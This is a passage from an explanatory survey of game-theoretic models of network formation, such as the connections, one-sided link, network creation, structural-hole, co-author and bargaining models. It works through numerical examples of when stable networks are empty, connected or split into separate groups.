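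Payoffs sum to about 140 in the tetrahedron and 167 in the star. In the star, the 15 players at the ends would earn 11.24 each, but the centre would lose 1.5, or 0.1 per link. That loss is enough to make the star unstable, even though its total payoff is higher.

### Payments between players

Small payments from the ends could keep the centre in place. In the five-player star with c = 0.55, if each end paid the centre 0.10, the centre would earn 0.20 and each end 0.60, and nobody would want to cut or add a link.

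Jackson and Wolinsky also define a version of stability in which two players can share the gains from a new link, so the link forms whenever their combined payoff rises. Under that rule, the outsider joins the circle of five. The outsider gains 0.70 from the link and the member loses 0.05, so any payment between those amounts from the outsider to the member leaves both better off. The empty network is still stable, because a link between two isolated players lowers their combined payoff by 0.10.

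Payments can also make an efficient network unstable, because their size depends on bargaining power. Jackson and Wolinsky show this with three players who always divide payoffs so that both players in a link gain equally from it. In the line from the first section, with player 2 in the centre, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.30, the payoffs total 1.30. Without the link between players 1 and 2, player 1 would have nothing and player 2 would still earn 0.20 from the link to player 3. Equal gains from their link therefore require player 2 to earn 0.20 more than player 1 and, by the same reasoning, 0.20 more than player 3. Player 2 gets 0.567 and players 1 and 3 get 0.367 each, so each of them pays player 2 δ²/3, or 0.083.

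The ends can avoid these payments by linking to each other. In the resulting triangle, all three players have the same position and each earns 0.40. Each end gains 0.033, the centre loses 0.167, and the total falls to 1.20. Without payments, the line was the only stable network at these numbers. With payments, only the triangle is stable when c is between δ − δ² and δ − 2δ²/3, which here means between 0.25 and 0.333. When c is between δ − 2δ²/3 and δ, the line is stable and the triangle is not.

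An employer might also prefer the triangle. In another version of the example, the three players are workers who bargain with a firm over wages, and the firm cannot immediately replace a worker who quits. With the same numbers, the firm's profit is 0.400 with the triangle and 0.392 with the line. The line produces more, but the worker at its centre can demand a larger share.

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for dividing the payoffs keeps an efficient network stable for every possible set of network values if the rule treats players in identical positions alike and keeps what a group earns within that group. Jackson's survey illustrates the proof with three players whose network is worth 1 with one link, 13/12 with two and 1 with three. The two-link network is efficient. Its centre must get at least 1/2, or the centre would cut a link and split 1 equally with the remaining partner.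 Each end must get at least 1/3, or the two ends would link and all three players would split 1 equally. These minimum shares add up to 7/6, which is more than the 13/12 the network is worth.

Dividing the total value equally among all players, linked or not, would make the efficient network stable, because each player would then gain only when the total rose. But a productive group would have to share its value with everyone outside it, and Jackson points out that such a group might do better by breaking away.

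## When one player can form a link alone

In the connections model, a circle of five can leave a sixth player outside because the member who let that player in would also have to pay for the link. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, study a game in which the player who wants a link pays its whole cost and the other player has no say. Every stable network in this game is either empty or connected, so no player stays isolated beside a linked group.

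Galeotti (2005), in *On Social and Economic Networks*, suggests that models in which both players must agree to a link fit friendships, joint papers and alliances between firms, while models in which one player can form a link alone fit web links, citations and telephone calls.

The game has two versions. With two-way flow, both players benefit from a link, whoever paid for it, as in a telephone call. With one-way flow, only the payer benefits, as when a scientist reads somebody else's working paper. In the simplest form of either version, each player's information is worth 1 to anyone who reaches it, however many steps away, and player i earns

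uᵢ = (number of other players i reaches) − c × (number of links i pays for)

Here c is the full cost of a link, whereas in the connections model each end pays c.

Since any player can create a link alone here, Nash equilibrium is no longer too weak a test. In a Nash network, no player can gain by adding, cutting or redirecting any number of their own links.

### Why nobody stays outside

Suppose flow is two-way and c = 1.5. Players 1 and 3 each pay for a link to player 2, and player 4 is isolated. Players 1 and 3 each reach two others and earn 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while player 2 earns 2 without paying anything. If player 4 also pays for a link to player 2, player 4 reaches three others and earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Player 2 gains 1 from the new link, but would have refused it if it also had to pay 1.5.

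The general proof is short. Suppose a Nash network has at least one link, and player i pays for a link to player j.

1. The link must give i access to players whom i could not otherwise reach, or i would save c by cutting it. Let a be the number of these players, including j. Since i keeps the link, a ≥ c.
2. Suppose player k has no path to i and j. By paying for a link to j, player k would reach the same a players and also i. The gain would be at least a + 1 − c, which is at least 1.
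3. Player k would therefore form the link, so the network cannot be a Nash network after all. Every player must already have a path to i and j.

Step 1 also rules out redundant links, so a Nash network is either empty or minimally connected, meaning that removing any link would disconnect it.

This is half of the replacement argument. The other half, which fails for isolated players, is not needed because only k has to want the new link. The margin of 1 is the value of reaching i, and it plays the same role as δ² in the connections model.

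If the link cost c is below 1, every minimally connected network is a Nash network, no matter who pays for which link. If c is between 1 and n − 1, a minimally connected network is a Nash network only when each link gives its payer access to at least c players, and the empty network is also a Nash network. If c is above n − 1, the empty network is the only Nash network.

### The general theorem

Bala and Goyal assume that players are identical and that a player's payoff, which need not be linear, rises with the number of players reached and falls with the number of links the player forms. Every Nash network is then empty or minimally connected, whether flow is one-way or two-way.

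For two-way flow, the proof above needs two changes. First, suppose player k is isolated beside a linked group in which player i pays for at least one link. Player i must be at least as well off as an isolated player, or i would cut every link that i pays for. If player k paid for one link to i, k would reach one more player than i does and pay for no more links than i. Player k would then be better off than i, and so better off than when isolated.

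Second, suppose there are two linked groups. Somebody in the smaller group, or in either group if they are equal in size, pays for a link and can redirect it to the other group. The old link gave access to at most everybody else in the player's own group, so the new one reaches more people for the same cost.

The result is more robust here than when links require both players' consent, because a player can redirect a link. In the connections model with consent, two linked pairs can stay separate if a second link costs much more than a first. A player who can form links alone can replace one link with another and avoid the cost of a second.

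Gilles considers a game in which one player pays for a link but the other must still consent. With two-way flow, the player who receives the link gains from it and has no reason to refuse. So in the connections model, outsiders stay out of the network because the player who accepts a link must also pay for it, not merely because that player can refuse. But if links need consent, the empty network is again a Nash equilibrium, whatever a link costs.

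### When only the payer benefits

With one-way flow, a network is connected if every player can reach every other player by following links from payer to recipient. An outsider can now receive information from a group without sending any back, so the proof needs another step.

*Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal 1996), the working paper that preceded the article, proves the result for linear payoffs. If c is below 1, a player who cannot reach somebody will form a link to them. If c is above 1, nobody forms a link to a player who has no links of their own to pass information along. The links from any player who forms one must therefore lead to a group whose members all reach one another.

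Suppose c = 1.5 and three players form such a group: player 1 pays for a link to player 2, player 2 for one to player 3, and player 3 for one to player 1. Each earns 0.5. An isolated player 4 can earn 1.5 by linking to player 1, without affecting anyone in the group. Player 3 can then redirect its link from player 1 to player 4, reaching player 4 directly and players 1 and 2 through player 4. This raises player 3's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5 at no extra cost, and the ring now includes all four players. In the general proof, outsiders first link to the group, and an insider then gains by linking to one of them.

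The theorem still allows many networks. With one-way flow and c below 1, Bala and Goyal count 5 Nash networks for three players, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six.

### Wheels and centre-sponsored stars

In many of these networks, some player could change a link without gaining or losing anything. Bala and Goyal therefore look for strict Nash networks, in which any player who changed their links would be worse off, and very few network shapes meet this condition.

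Galeotti (2004), in *One-way Flow Networks*, illustrates the argument under one-way flow with a three-player example. Player 1 pays for links to players 2 and 3, and each of them pays for a link to player 1. Player 2 could link to player 3 instead and still reach player 1 through player 3, so the network is not a strict equilibrium.

The same argument applies whenever two players, j and k, pay for links to i. Player j could link to k instead and still reach i. In a strict Nash network, each player therefore receives at most one link, and in a connected network each must receive at least one. The only connected network with n links is the wheel, a ring in which each player pays for a link to the next. Of the 1,069 Nash networks for five players, 24 are wheels.

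Suppose flow is two-way, player i pays for a link to j, and j also has a link with k. Player i could link to k instead and reach j through k. So in a strict Nash network, a player who receives a link has no other links. The only connected network like this is the centre-sponsored star, in which the player at the centre pays for a link to every other player.

With linear payoffs, the strict Nash networks at each link cost are:

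| Link cost | One-way flow | Two-way flow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wheel | Centre-sponsored star |
| Between 1 and n − 1 | Wheel and empty | Empty |
| Above n − 1 | Empty | Empty |

A player in a wheel reaches everybody else through a single link, so the link is worth n − 1. The centre of a star reaches only one player through each link, so it drops its links when c rises above 1. Galeotti's thesis explains that the centre ignores the benefit each link brings to the other players. With five players and c = 1.2, the payoffs in the centre-sponsored star sum to 15.2, but the centre's own payoff is −0.8.

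If the four ends paid for the links instead, each would earn 2.8 and the centre would earn 4. That star is a Nash network but not a strict one, because each end could link to another end instead of the centre and earn the same.

Individual and total payoffs conflict less under one-way flow. When c is below n − 1, the wheel is the only efficient network, and it is also a strict Nash network. However, if c is above 1, the players may still end up with the empty network.

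In *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs*, Larrosa and Tohmé (2026) show that every strict Nash network is also a wheel under a different payment rule. Each player pays a share of the cost of every link through which information reaches them, including links that others formed. The result assumes that each player's information is worth more than one such share. In the wheel, each player pays n − 1 of these shares instead of the cost of one link.

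### How players reach these networks

Bala and Goyal also ask whether players who do not coordinate would form a wheel. In their learning model, each player in each period either keeps the same links or switches to a best response to the other players' current links. If several are equally good, the player picks one at random. Players do not look ahead, but they must know who has links with whom.

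With one-way flow and c below 1, this process reaches a wheel with probability one from any starting network. The proof constructs one route to the wheel:

1. Some player, say player n, chooses a best response and now reaches everybody.
2. A player with no links, except perhaps one to player n, can now reach everybody by linking to n.
3. Another player links to that player, a third links to the second, and so on, which builds a chain whose newest member always reaches everybody.
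4. When the chain includes all the players, player n drops his or her old links and links to the newest member, which closes the wheel.

Each of these moves is a best response, so the players always have a positive chance of following this route. Once they form a wheel, no player wants to change their links.

If c is above 1, the process ends in a wheel or in the empty network, and the order of moves can decide which. Suppose c is between 1 and 2, and three players start in a one-way star, where player 1 pays for links to players 2 and 3 and each of them pays for a link to player 1. If player 2 moves first and switches to player 3, player 1 can drop the link to player 3, which leaves a wheel. But if player 1 moves first, player 1 cuts both links, since each brings access to only one player. Player 3 then switches from player 1 to player 2, player 2 cuts the link to player 1, and player 3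 cuts the last link, which leaves the network empty.

Players converged quickly in simulations. Seven players can form about four trillion different one-way networks, but with c below 1 and a 40% chance of revising in each period, they reached a wheel in fewer than 40 periods on average. They settled even faster with c between 1 and 2. In that range, none of the 2,000 runs for each group size of five, six or seven players ended in the empty network.

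The result depends on two features of the learning process. Players choose randomly between equally good responses, which moves them away from Nash networks that are not strict. They also occasionally keep their current links, which prevents them from all reacting at once and alternating between two networks forever.

With two-way flow, random choice can also destroy a valuable network. Suppose c = 1.2 and players 1 and 3 each pay for a link to player 2. Player 1 loses nothing by switching to player 3. But player 3 can then reach player 1 without paying, and the link to player 2 costs 1.2 and brings in only 1, so player 3 cuts it. Player 1 is then paying 1.2 to reach only player 3, and cuts the last link. The three players' total payoff falls from 3.6 to 0, even though no player made a move that lowered their own payoff.

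### What decay changes

If value falls with distance, as in the connections model, the replacement argument still applies, so Nash networks with two-way flow are still empty or connected. But they may contain redundant links, because a player can gain from a direct link that only shortens a path.

Even a little decay changes which networks are strict, because it removes the indifference that ruled out other shapes. Suppose five players are in a periphery-sponsored star, where each end forms its own link to the centre. With δ = 0.95, an end gets 0.95 + 3 × 0.9025 = 3.66 by linking to the centre, but only 3.57 by linking to another end. This star is therefore a strict Nash network for any c between about 0.05 and 3.66. Without decay, only the empty network was strict when c was above 1.

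*Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay* (De Jaegher and Kamphorst, 2009) describes the strict Nash networks when decay is too small to make redundant links worthwhile. A player who links to a group must choose its best-informed member, the one who gets the most information from the rest. At most one player receives more than one link. The longest distance in such a network has no upper limit, but the number of players required grows exponentially with that distance. The periphery-sponsored star is the most stable shape.

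With one-way flow, decay can prevent the players from settling on a network. In a wheel of four, each player receives one other player's information through three links. If c is below δ − δ³, a player gains by adding a direct link to that player. For c between δ − δ² and δ − δ³, the players in Bala and Goyal's simulations sometimes kept trying to form a wheel and then abandoning it.

Bala and Goyal ran simulations for more than 2,000 combinations of cost and decay at each group size. Groups of three always settled, and groups of nine settled in 76% of the combinations. Larger groups often formed several small wheels with links between them.

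*Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) lets players influence how much information gets through. Information passes between groups through their common members, and its value depends on how intensely each group communicates.

### Network creation games

Computer scientists usually start from the network creation game that Fabrikant and colleagues proposed in 2003. A player pays a price α for each link, the other end can use it for free, and each player tries to minimise

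α × (number of links paid for) + (sum of distances to all other players)

This resembles two-way flow with decay, except that the distance to an unreachable player is usually treated as infinite. Anyone who cannot reach somebody therefore has an infinite cost, which they can always make finite by buying a link to every other player. As a result, every equilibrium is connected, however large α is, and the empty network is never an equilibrium. Connectivity is in effect an assumption of this model, whereas Bala and Goyal derive it from a comparison of costs and benefits.

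The same convention causes a problem when both players must agree to a link and pay for it, as in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025). If three players have no links, adding one still leaves the two linked players with infinite costs, because neither can reach the third. Taken literally, the definitions therefore make the empty network pairwise stable, which the model is probably not meant to allow.

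*Network Connection Games with Disconnected Equilibria* (Brandes, Hoefer and Nick, 2008) replaces infinity with a finite penalty β for each unreachable player. If β is greater than n − 1, the longest possible distance between two connected players, the replacement argument works again. A link to j saves an outsider at least β − 2 more than it saves an insider. Every equilibrium is then empty or connected, and the empty network is an equilibrium exactly when α is at least β − 1.

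With a smaller penalty, a linked group can leave a player outside even though nobody needs consent. Suppose α = 3.5 and β = 2.5, five players form a circle in which each is responsible for one link, and a sixth is isolated. A member's distances to the others in the circle sum to 6, and would sum to 10 if the member cut their own link. The link therefore saves 4, which is more than α. The outsider's penalties total 12.5, and linking to the circle would replace them with distances that sum to 11, saving only 1.5. A member would also save only 1.5 by linking to the outsider. Both savings are less than α, so neither player adds the link, and no other change by a single player helps either. A member's existing link saves more because cutting it would put two of the others three and four steps away, and both distances are greater than the penalty of 2.5 for being disconnected from a player.

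This problem does not arise in the game that de la Haye and colleagues study, where players count everybody within two steps. A player three steps away counts the same as an unreachable one, so a longer path is never worse than no path. That is why "empty or connected" is a real result in their game.

Because the standard game assumes connectivity, research on it focuses on how inefficient the connected networks can be. Inefficiency is usually measured by the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. According to Gawendowicz and colleagues, two decades of work have shown that this ratio stays below a fixed limit for almost all link prices in the original game, however many players there are.

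In a related game, each player cares only about the distance to the player furthest from them. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) proves that the ratio has no fixed upper limit in this game. At a link price of 1, it can grow roughly as 2^√(log₂ n). OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, and Schlegel verified it.

These inefficient equilibria are not strict, because some players could add a link at a cost of 1, bring their furthest contact one step closer, and be as well off as before. If links cost any less, these players would gain by adding one, and the network would no longer be an equilibrium.

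For the original game, the main open question is whether the ratio can also grow without limit when the link price is proportional to the number of players, n. If the price is at least 2n, every equilibrium is minimally connected and the ratio is bounded.

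## When players are paid for connecting others

*Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) studies a model in which a player who lets an outsider into a linked group collects a fee for every connection the new link makes possible. As in the connections model, both players must consent to a link, and it costs each of them c, but no player stays isolated while others form a linked group.

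The sociologist Ronald Burt uses the term "structural hole" for a gap between groups that somebody could bridge. *Structural Holes in Social Networks with Exogenous Cliques* (Rubí-Barceló, 2017) describes his study of 673 managers at a large American electronics company. In that study, the managers who bridged such gaps had a disproportionate share of the high pay, promotions and good ideas. Burt suspected that this advantage would disappear if everybody tried to become a bridge. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, everybody does try, but one player in a large group can still end up as the only bridge.

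### How each pair divides its surplus

Every pair of players with a path between them creates one unit of surplus, for example by trading. Two players with a direct link get half each. Otherwise they share the unit equally with every essential player, meaning anyone who lies on all the paths between them. In the line 1–2–3, players 1 and 3 each get a third of the unit they create, and player 2 gets the other third.

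In a circle of four, players 1 and 3 can trade through either 2 or 4. Competition between 2 and 4 drives the fee to zero, so players 1 and 3 split the gains from their trade equally, as if they had a direct link.

Let e(i,j) be the number of essential players between i and j. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ(g) = Σⱼ 1/(e(i,j) + 2) + Σⱼₖ 1/(e(j,k) + 2) − c · nᵢ(g)

The first sum is i's gain from access, taken over every player j whom i can reach. The second is i's income from intermediation, taken over every pair j and k for whom i is essential, with each pair counted once. As before, nᵢ(g) is the number of links i holds.

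Here, a long path can divide the surplus among more people, but it doesn't reduce the surplus as it does in the connections model.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo also use a stricter test of stability. A network is a bilateral equilibrium if:

1. no player would gain by cutting any number of his or her own links; and
2. no two players could gain by changing their links together, where they may add a link to each other and cut any of their old ones at the same time. A joint change counts if one player gains and the other does not lose.

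Under pairwise stability, adding a link and cutting a link are separate moves. Under bilateral equilibrium, two players can also drop old partners and link to each other in a single move. In a strict bilateral equilibrium, a player who changes the network alone must end up worse off, and any joint change by two players must leave at least one of them worse off.

### Why a linked group admits outsiders

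In the connections model with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, a member of the circle of five would lose 0.05 by linking to an isolated sixth player. When players are paid for connecting others, the member gets 1/2 from trading with the outsider and 1/3 for connecting the outsider to each of the other four members, for a total of 1.83, or 1.28 after the link cost. The outsider gets 1/2 from the member and 1/3 from each of the other four, which is also 1.83.

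When a link joins separate groups, the two players who form it always gain equally. Every newly connected pair has to use the link, so both players take part in every new trade, either as traders or as essential intermediaries, and everyone who takes part gets the same share. One player's gain in access therefore equals the other's gain in intermediation. The surplus of the pairs that could already trade does not change.

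So the insider wants the link whenever the outsider does, unlike in the connections model. We still need to show that the link is worth its cost. Suppose a linked group is in equilibrium and player k is outside it. Every linked group has at least two members who are essential to nobody, such as the ends of a line or any two members of a circle. Let i be one of them.

- If i has only one link, to player j, then j must find that link worth at least c. A link to k would bring j the same direct share and the same fees for connecting the new partner to everyone else. It would also bring 1/3 for connecting k to i. So it is worth at least c + 1/3 to j, and the same to k.
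- If i has two or more links, i's gains from access must cover at least 2c, because i earns no fees. By linking to i, player k would reach the same people with one more intermediary on the way. An extra intermediary never cuts a share by more than a third, so k would get more than c from these people and another 1/2 from i. The link is worth the same amount to i.

Either way, both players want the link, so the original network was not an equilibrium. If k already has partners, the link connects more pairs and is worth more. Every bilateral equilibrium is therefore empty or connected. The first case repeats the replacement argument, with a margin of 1/3 instead of δ².

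The proof requires only that a player can cut several of their own links and that a pair can add one, not that players can swap partners, so the result already holds under pairwise Nash stability.

The empty network can still be stable. Two isolated players get 1/2 each from a link, so neither wants to form one if c is above 1/2. The connections model has the same coordination failure. But once a group has formed and is worth keeping, everyone else joins it.

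### A star of ten players

In a star of ten players, each outer player gets 1/2 from trading with the centre and 1/3 from each of the eight other outer players, for a payoff of 3.17 − c. The centre gets 1/2 from each of its nine partners, or 4.5, and 1/3 from each of the 36 pairs of outer players, or 12, for a payoff of 16.5 − 9c.

Two outer players could avoid the centre's fee by linking to each other. Each would then get 1/2 from their trade instead of 1/3, so they prefer to pay the fee if c is above 1/6.

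The centre keeps its links if c is below 1.83, its average benefit per link. Cutting just one would reduce its benefits by 3.17, because it would also no longer connect that outer player to the other eight. Each link the centre cuts makes the remaining ones less valuable, so when c is between 1.83 and 3.17, it would lose by cutting any one link but gain by cutting all nine. The star is then pairwise stable but not a bilateral equilibrium, which cannot happen in the connections model.

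With δ = 0.5, a direct link brings each player the same 0.5 in both models, which makes the two stars easy to compare:

| Ten-player star | Link cost | Centre | Each outer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections model, δ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| Connections model, δ = 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 1.95 |
| Paid intermediaries | 0.45 | 12.45 | 2.72 |
| Paid intermediaries | 0.55 | 11.55 | 2.62 |

The centre of a star earns the least in the connections model, but it usually earns by far the most when intermediaries are paid. Goyal and Vega-Redondo present this as a general contrast, but the centre earns less than the others when links are near the highest cost the star can sustain. In a star of n players, the centre earns more than the others only if the link cost c is below n/6, while the star lasts until c reaches (n + 1)/6. With ten players and c = 1.8, the centre earns 0.30 and the others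 earn 1.37 each.

At any fixed link cost, the inequality grows with group size. Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, notes that the ratio of the centre's payoff to an outer player's has no upper limit, even though the players are identical. At c = 1, the centre earns about 3.5 times as much as an outer player in a group of ten, and about 49 times as much in a group of a hundred.

Hojman and Szeidl (2008), in *Core and periphery in networks*, also find a star whose centre earns more than the others, but for a different reason. In their model, the centre has no link costs because the outer players pay for all the links.

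### Why long paths and circles fail

Suppose ten players form two linked hubs, A and B, with four outer players each, and the link cost is c = 1. An outer player at hub A can replace the link to A with a link to B. The player then reaches B and B's four outer players through one fewer intermediary, and A and A's three remaining outer players through one more. The first group is larger by one, so the player gains 1/12, or about 0.08, at no extra link cost. Hub B gains 0.58 after paying for its new link, because it is now an intermediary between the newcomer and all the other players.

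The move makes B the larger hub, so A's other outer players have even more reason to follow. At c = 1, each such move benefits both B and the player who moves, and the moves continue until all the players form a star around B.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo prove more generally that in a large group, a star is the only minimally connected network that can be a strict bilateral equilibrium. In any other, a player at the edge can bypass an intermediary by linking to a more central player, and both players gain a little on each of many trades. As the group grows, the sum of these gains eventually exceeds the cost of any link. The argument also suggests why newcomers might link to people who already have many links. Physicists' models of growing networks usually assume this pattern, known as preferential attachment.

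A circle is pairwise stable for a wide range of costs, but two players on opposite sides can gain by breaking it together. In a circle of ten, nobody pays a fee and each player earns 4.5 − 2c. The two players can link to each other and each cut one old link so that the network becomes a line with them in the middle. Both still have two links. Their gains from access fall from 4.5 to 2.73 because they now have to pay intermediaries, but each collects 3.37 in fees, so their payoffs rise to 6.10 − 2c.

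The two players in the middle of the line gain at the others' expense. All 45 pairs can still trade, so the total surplus is the same as in the circle, and players still get an average of 4.5 before link costs. In a line, players nearer the middle always get more than players nearer the ends, so the middle two must get more than 4.5.

The remaining networks have either several circles or one circle with many players outside it. If there are several circles, two players can always rearrange their links without losing anything, which a strict equilibrium does not allow. If there is one circle, the outsiders must all link to the same member of it. Two other members can then break the circle open and earn fees from trades with the outsiders.

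That leaves the following strict bilateral equilibria in large groups:

| Link cost | Strict bilateral equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | None |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | Star |
| Between 1/2 and (n + 1)/6 | Star and empty |
| Above (n + 1)/6 | Empty |

Every minimally connected network, including the star, is efficient here because it uses n − 1 links to let every pair trade. Such networks create more surplus than they cost when c is below n/4. When c is between (n + 1)/6 and n/4, a large group would produce more in total as a star than with no links, but the centre would not get enough of the total to stay.

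### Smoother fees, broken promises and limits on links

The star result depends on several assumptions, the most extreme being that any second route eliminates all fees. Goyal and Vega-Redondo consider an alternative in which trades follow a shortest path and everyone on that path gets an equal share, even if other routes exist. Members of a circle then earn fees too. By symmetry, each still gets 4.5 in a circle of ten, and the two players who turn it into a line still get 6.10. The star remains the only strict equilibrium among minimally connected networks, but they do not check every network under this rule.

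In *The formation of a core-periphery structure in heterogeneous financial networks*, van der Leij, in 't Veld and Hommes (2016) assume that competition reduces fees without eliminating them. They want to explain why lending markets often have a core of banks that all trade with each other and a periphery of banks that trade only with the core. They find that when banks are identical, this structure is not stable if every core bank is linked to every peripheral bank. If peripheral banks are content to trade with each other through the core, core banks could likewise trade with each other through the periphery and save the cost of their direct links. A very large periphery also makes the core so profitable that peripheral banks add links to join it. Competition among identical banks therefore limits inequality, although some unequal networks remain stable.

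Another assumption is that two players who agree to cut links will both do so. When two members of a circle of ten agree to form a line, either could secretly keep their old link. If the other cuts theirs as promised, the player who keeps the link gains a further 2.43 − c. Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that if players reject agreements that one side would break, a large enough circle becomes a strict equilibrium.

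They still consider the star more durable. If a circle loses one link by accident, it becomes a line, and a series of credible moves can then lead to a star. A star that loses one link becomes a star again if c is above 5/12. At lower costs, they expect the network to keep switching between the two shapes.

Limits on the number of links matter most. The 2005 draft of *Structural holes in social networks* argues informally that such limits would produce several hubs, each with its own outer players, and that large differences in payoffs would remain. The published version (2007) concludes the opposite. If nobody can hold many links, some players must be far apart, and they link to each other to avoid paying a long chain of intermediaries. This creates a circle in which everybody earns the same. A limit on links cannot by itself stop two players from turning the circle into a line, since each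 keeps two links, so this result probably also requires agreements to be credible.

Houy (2009), in *Structural holes in social networks: A remark*, extends the results to another stricter definition of equilibrium, in which every combination of choices that produces a network must be an equilibrium. Players form links as in Myerson's consent game, where different combinations can produce the same network because an unanswered proposal has no effect.

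In all these versions, players start with no ties. Rubí-Barceló keeps the same payoffs but places players in departments whose members already have free links to each other, so only links between departments have a cost. Paid intermediaries are then harder to sustain, because a department offers many paths that bypass them. If the linked part of the organisation is large enough, no bilateral equilibrium contains an essential player.

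The proof that everybody joins can also fail when some links are free. It compares an outsider with an insider who earns no fees but still finds a costly link worth keeping. If everyone who earns no fees has only free links, no such insider exists, and a small department can stay isolated beside a linked group when links between departments cost enough. Cabau and Tenev (2026), in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, find that separate groups can also survive when intermediaries see only the part of the network around them.

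## Identical players who split into separate groups

Identical players with complete information can settle into several groups when the links they already have make a new one less valuable or more costly, as can happen in the models below. The replacement argument does not rule this out, because it also assumes that an outsider can gain as much from a link as an insider does.

### Co-authors with limited time

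In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, the players are researchers and the links are joint projects. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among his or her projects. A project between i and j gives each of them

1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of projects i has. The first two terms are the time that each puts in, and the third is an extra benefit from working together. A researcher's payoff is the sum over all of his or her projects, or 0 without any. Projects have no direct cost, but a new one takes time away from the others.

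Suppose six researchers split into a pair and a group of four who all work with each other. Each member of the pair earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each member of the group has three projects worth 0.778 each and earns 2.333.

A member of the group would like to work with a member of the pair, which would raise the group member's payoff to 2.875. But the pair member would refuse, because his or her payoff would fall from 3 to 2.875. The new project would add 0.875, but the old one would lose a third of its value because the pair member would spend only half of his or her time on it. Nobody wants to drop a project either, because a group member would then earn 2 and a pair member would earn nothing. The network is therefore pairwise stable.

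The pair member's answer depends on how busy the new partner is:

| Projects the new partner already has | Worth of the new project | Loss on the old project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 | −0.125 |

The replacement argument fails here for two reasons. A partner becomes less valuable with each additional project they take on, and a new project reduces a pair member's payoff from existing work by 1 but a group member's by only 0.333.

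The second row of the table shows that two pairs cannot stay apart. If players 1 and 2 form one pair and players 3 and 4 the other, they can go on adding projects until all four work together:

| Project added | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 3.25, 3.25, 2 | 10.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.78, 2, 2.78, 2 | 9.56 |
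| 2 and 4 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 9.33 |

Each new project benefits the two researchers who start it, but all four end up worse off than they were in pairs. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that separate pairs are the efficient network when the number of researchers is even. Stable networks tend to have too many links because researchers consider only part of the harm that a new project does to their existing co-authors.

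They also prove that every stable network consists of fully linked groups of different sizes. Two researchers with equally many projects always want to work together, and anyone who accepts a busy partner would also accept a less busy one. Suppose each member of a smaller group has a projects and each member of a larger group has b. A member of the smaller group gains from a project with a member of the larger one if

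a(a + 2) > b + 1

Two groups stay separate only if the larger group's size is at least the square of the smaller's. A pair can therefore exist beside a group of four, so the smallest number of researchers who can split is six. A pair can't exist beside a group of three, because a link between the groups would leave the pair member indifferent and benefit the other researcher. The next group after four must have at least 16 members and the one after that at least 256, so 1,000 researchers can form at most four groups.

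The 1996 article gives the condition as m > n², where m and n are the numbers of members. Read literally, this would exclude the pair and the group of four, because 4 is not greater than 2². But the inequality in the proof applies to the number of links each member has, which is 3 in the group of four and 1 in the pair, and 3 is greater than 1².

### Bargaining partners

Gauer and Hellmann, in *Strategic Formation of Homogeneous Bargaining Networks*, study players who need a partner to make a deal. The players first form links, each of which costs both linked players c, and then play Manea's (2011) bargaining game. In each period, one link is chosen at random, and one of its two players proposes how to divide one unit of surplus. If the other accepts, both leave and identical newcomers take their places, so the network stays the same. Otherwise, both stay and wait for another chance to bargain.

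Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = vᵢ − c · nᵢ

where vᵢ is the share that i can expect from bargaining. When players are infinitely patient, this share depends only on how scarce partners are. In a line of three, the two ends compete for the centre, so the centre gets 2/3 of a deal and the ends get 1/3. More generally, if M players have no links with one another and share only L partners, with L smaller than M, each of them gets L/(L + M) and each partner gets M/(L + M). Shares are fixed in this way for the group with the greatest shortage, then for the next, and all the remaining linked players get half.

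Suppose c = 0.3 and four players form two pairs. Each player gets 0.5 from bargaining and keeps 0.2 after the link cost. If players 2 and 3 linked, the four would form a line. The line has enough partners for everyone, so each player would still get 0.5 from bargaining. The new link would leave players 2 and 3 each 0.3 worse off, so the two pairs are stable.

In the connections model, a new contact adds to the value a player already has. Here each player makes only one deal, so a second partner is useful only because the player can threaten to deal with them instead. Reaching more players is therefore not valuable in itself, as the connections model assumes it is. A link to player 2 is worth 0.5 to player 1, who has no other partner, but nothing to player 3, who already has one.

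Gauer and Hellmann find all the stable networks, apart from some that are stable only at one exact link cost:

| Link cost | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Circles with an odd number of players, up to 1/(2c), alone or beside either separate pairs or one isolated player; or separate pairs alone |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | Separate pairs, with one isolated player if the number of players is odd |
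| Above 1/2 | Empty |

The isolated player in the middle row could offer a link to a member of a pair. That member's share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because two partners would compete for the same deal. But the gain of 1/6 is less than the link cost, so the member would refuse.

When links cost less, players in a circle keep a second link to protect their bargaining position. With c = 0.08, a member of a circle of five who cut a link would become the end of a line of five. The first, third and fifth players in the line would then compete for the other two, so the member would save 0.08 but lose 0.1 as their share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. A link to another circle would add a cost and leave everybody's share at 0.5. Ten players can therefore settle into two circles of five, with payoffs of 0.34 each, although they would earn 0.42 each in five pairs.

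No stable network connects four, six or any larger even number of players, again leaving aside exact link costs. This is almost the reverse of "empty or connected". Gauer and Hellmann acknowledge that the result depends on players being patient. If players are impatient and link costs are very low, the complete network can be stable, because every extra link has some value when it might be the first one selected by chance.

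### Congested contacts

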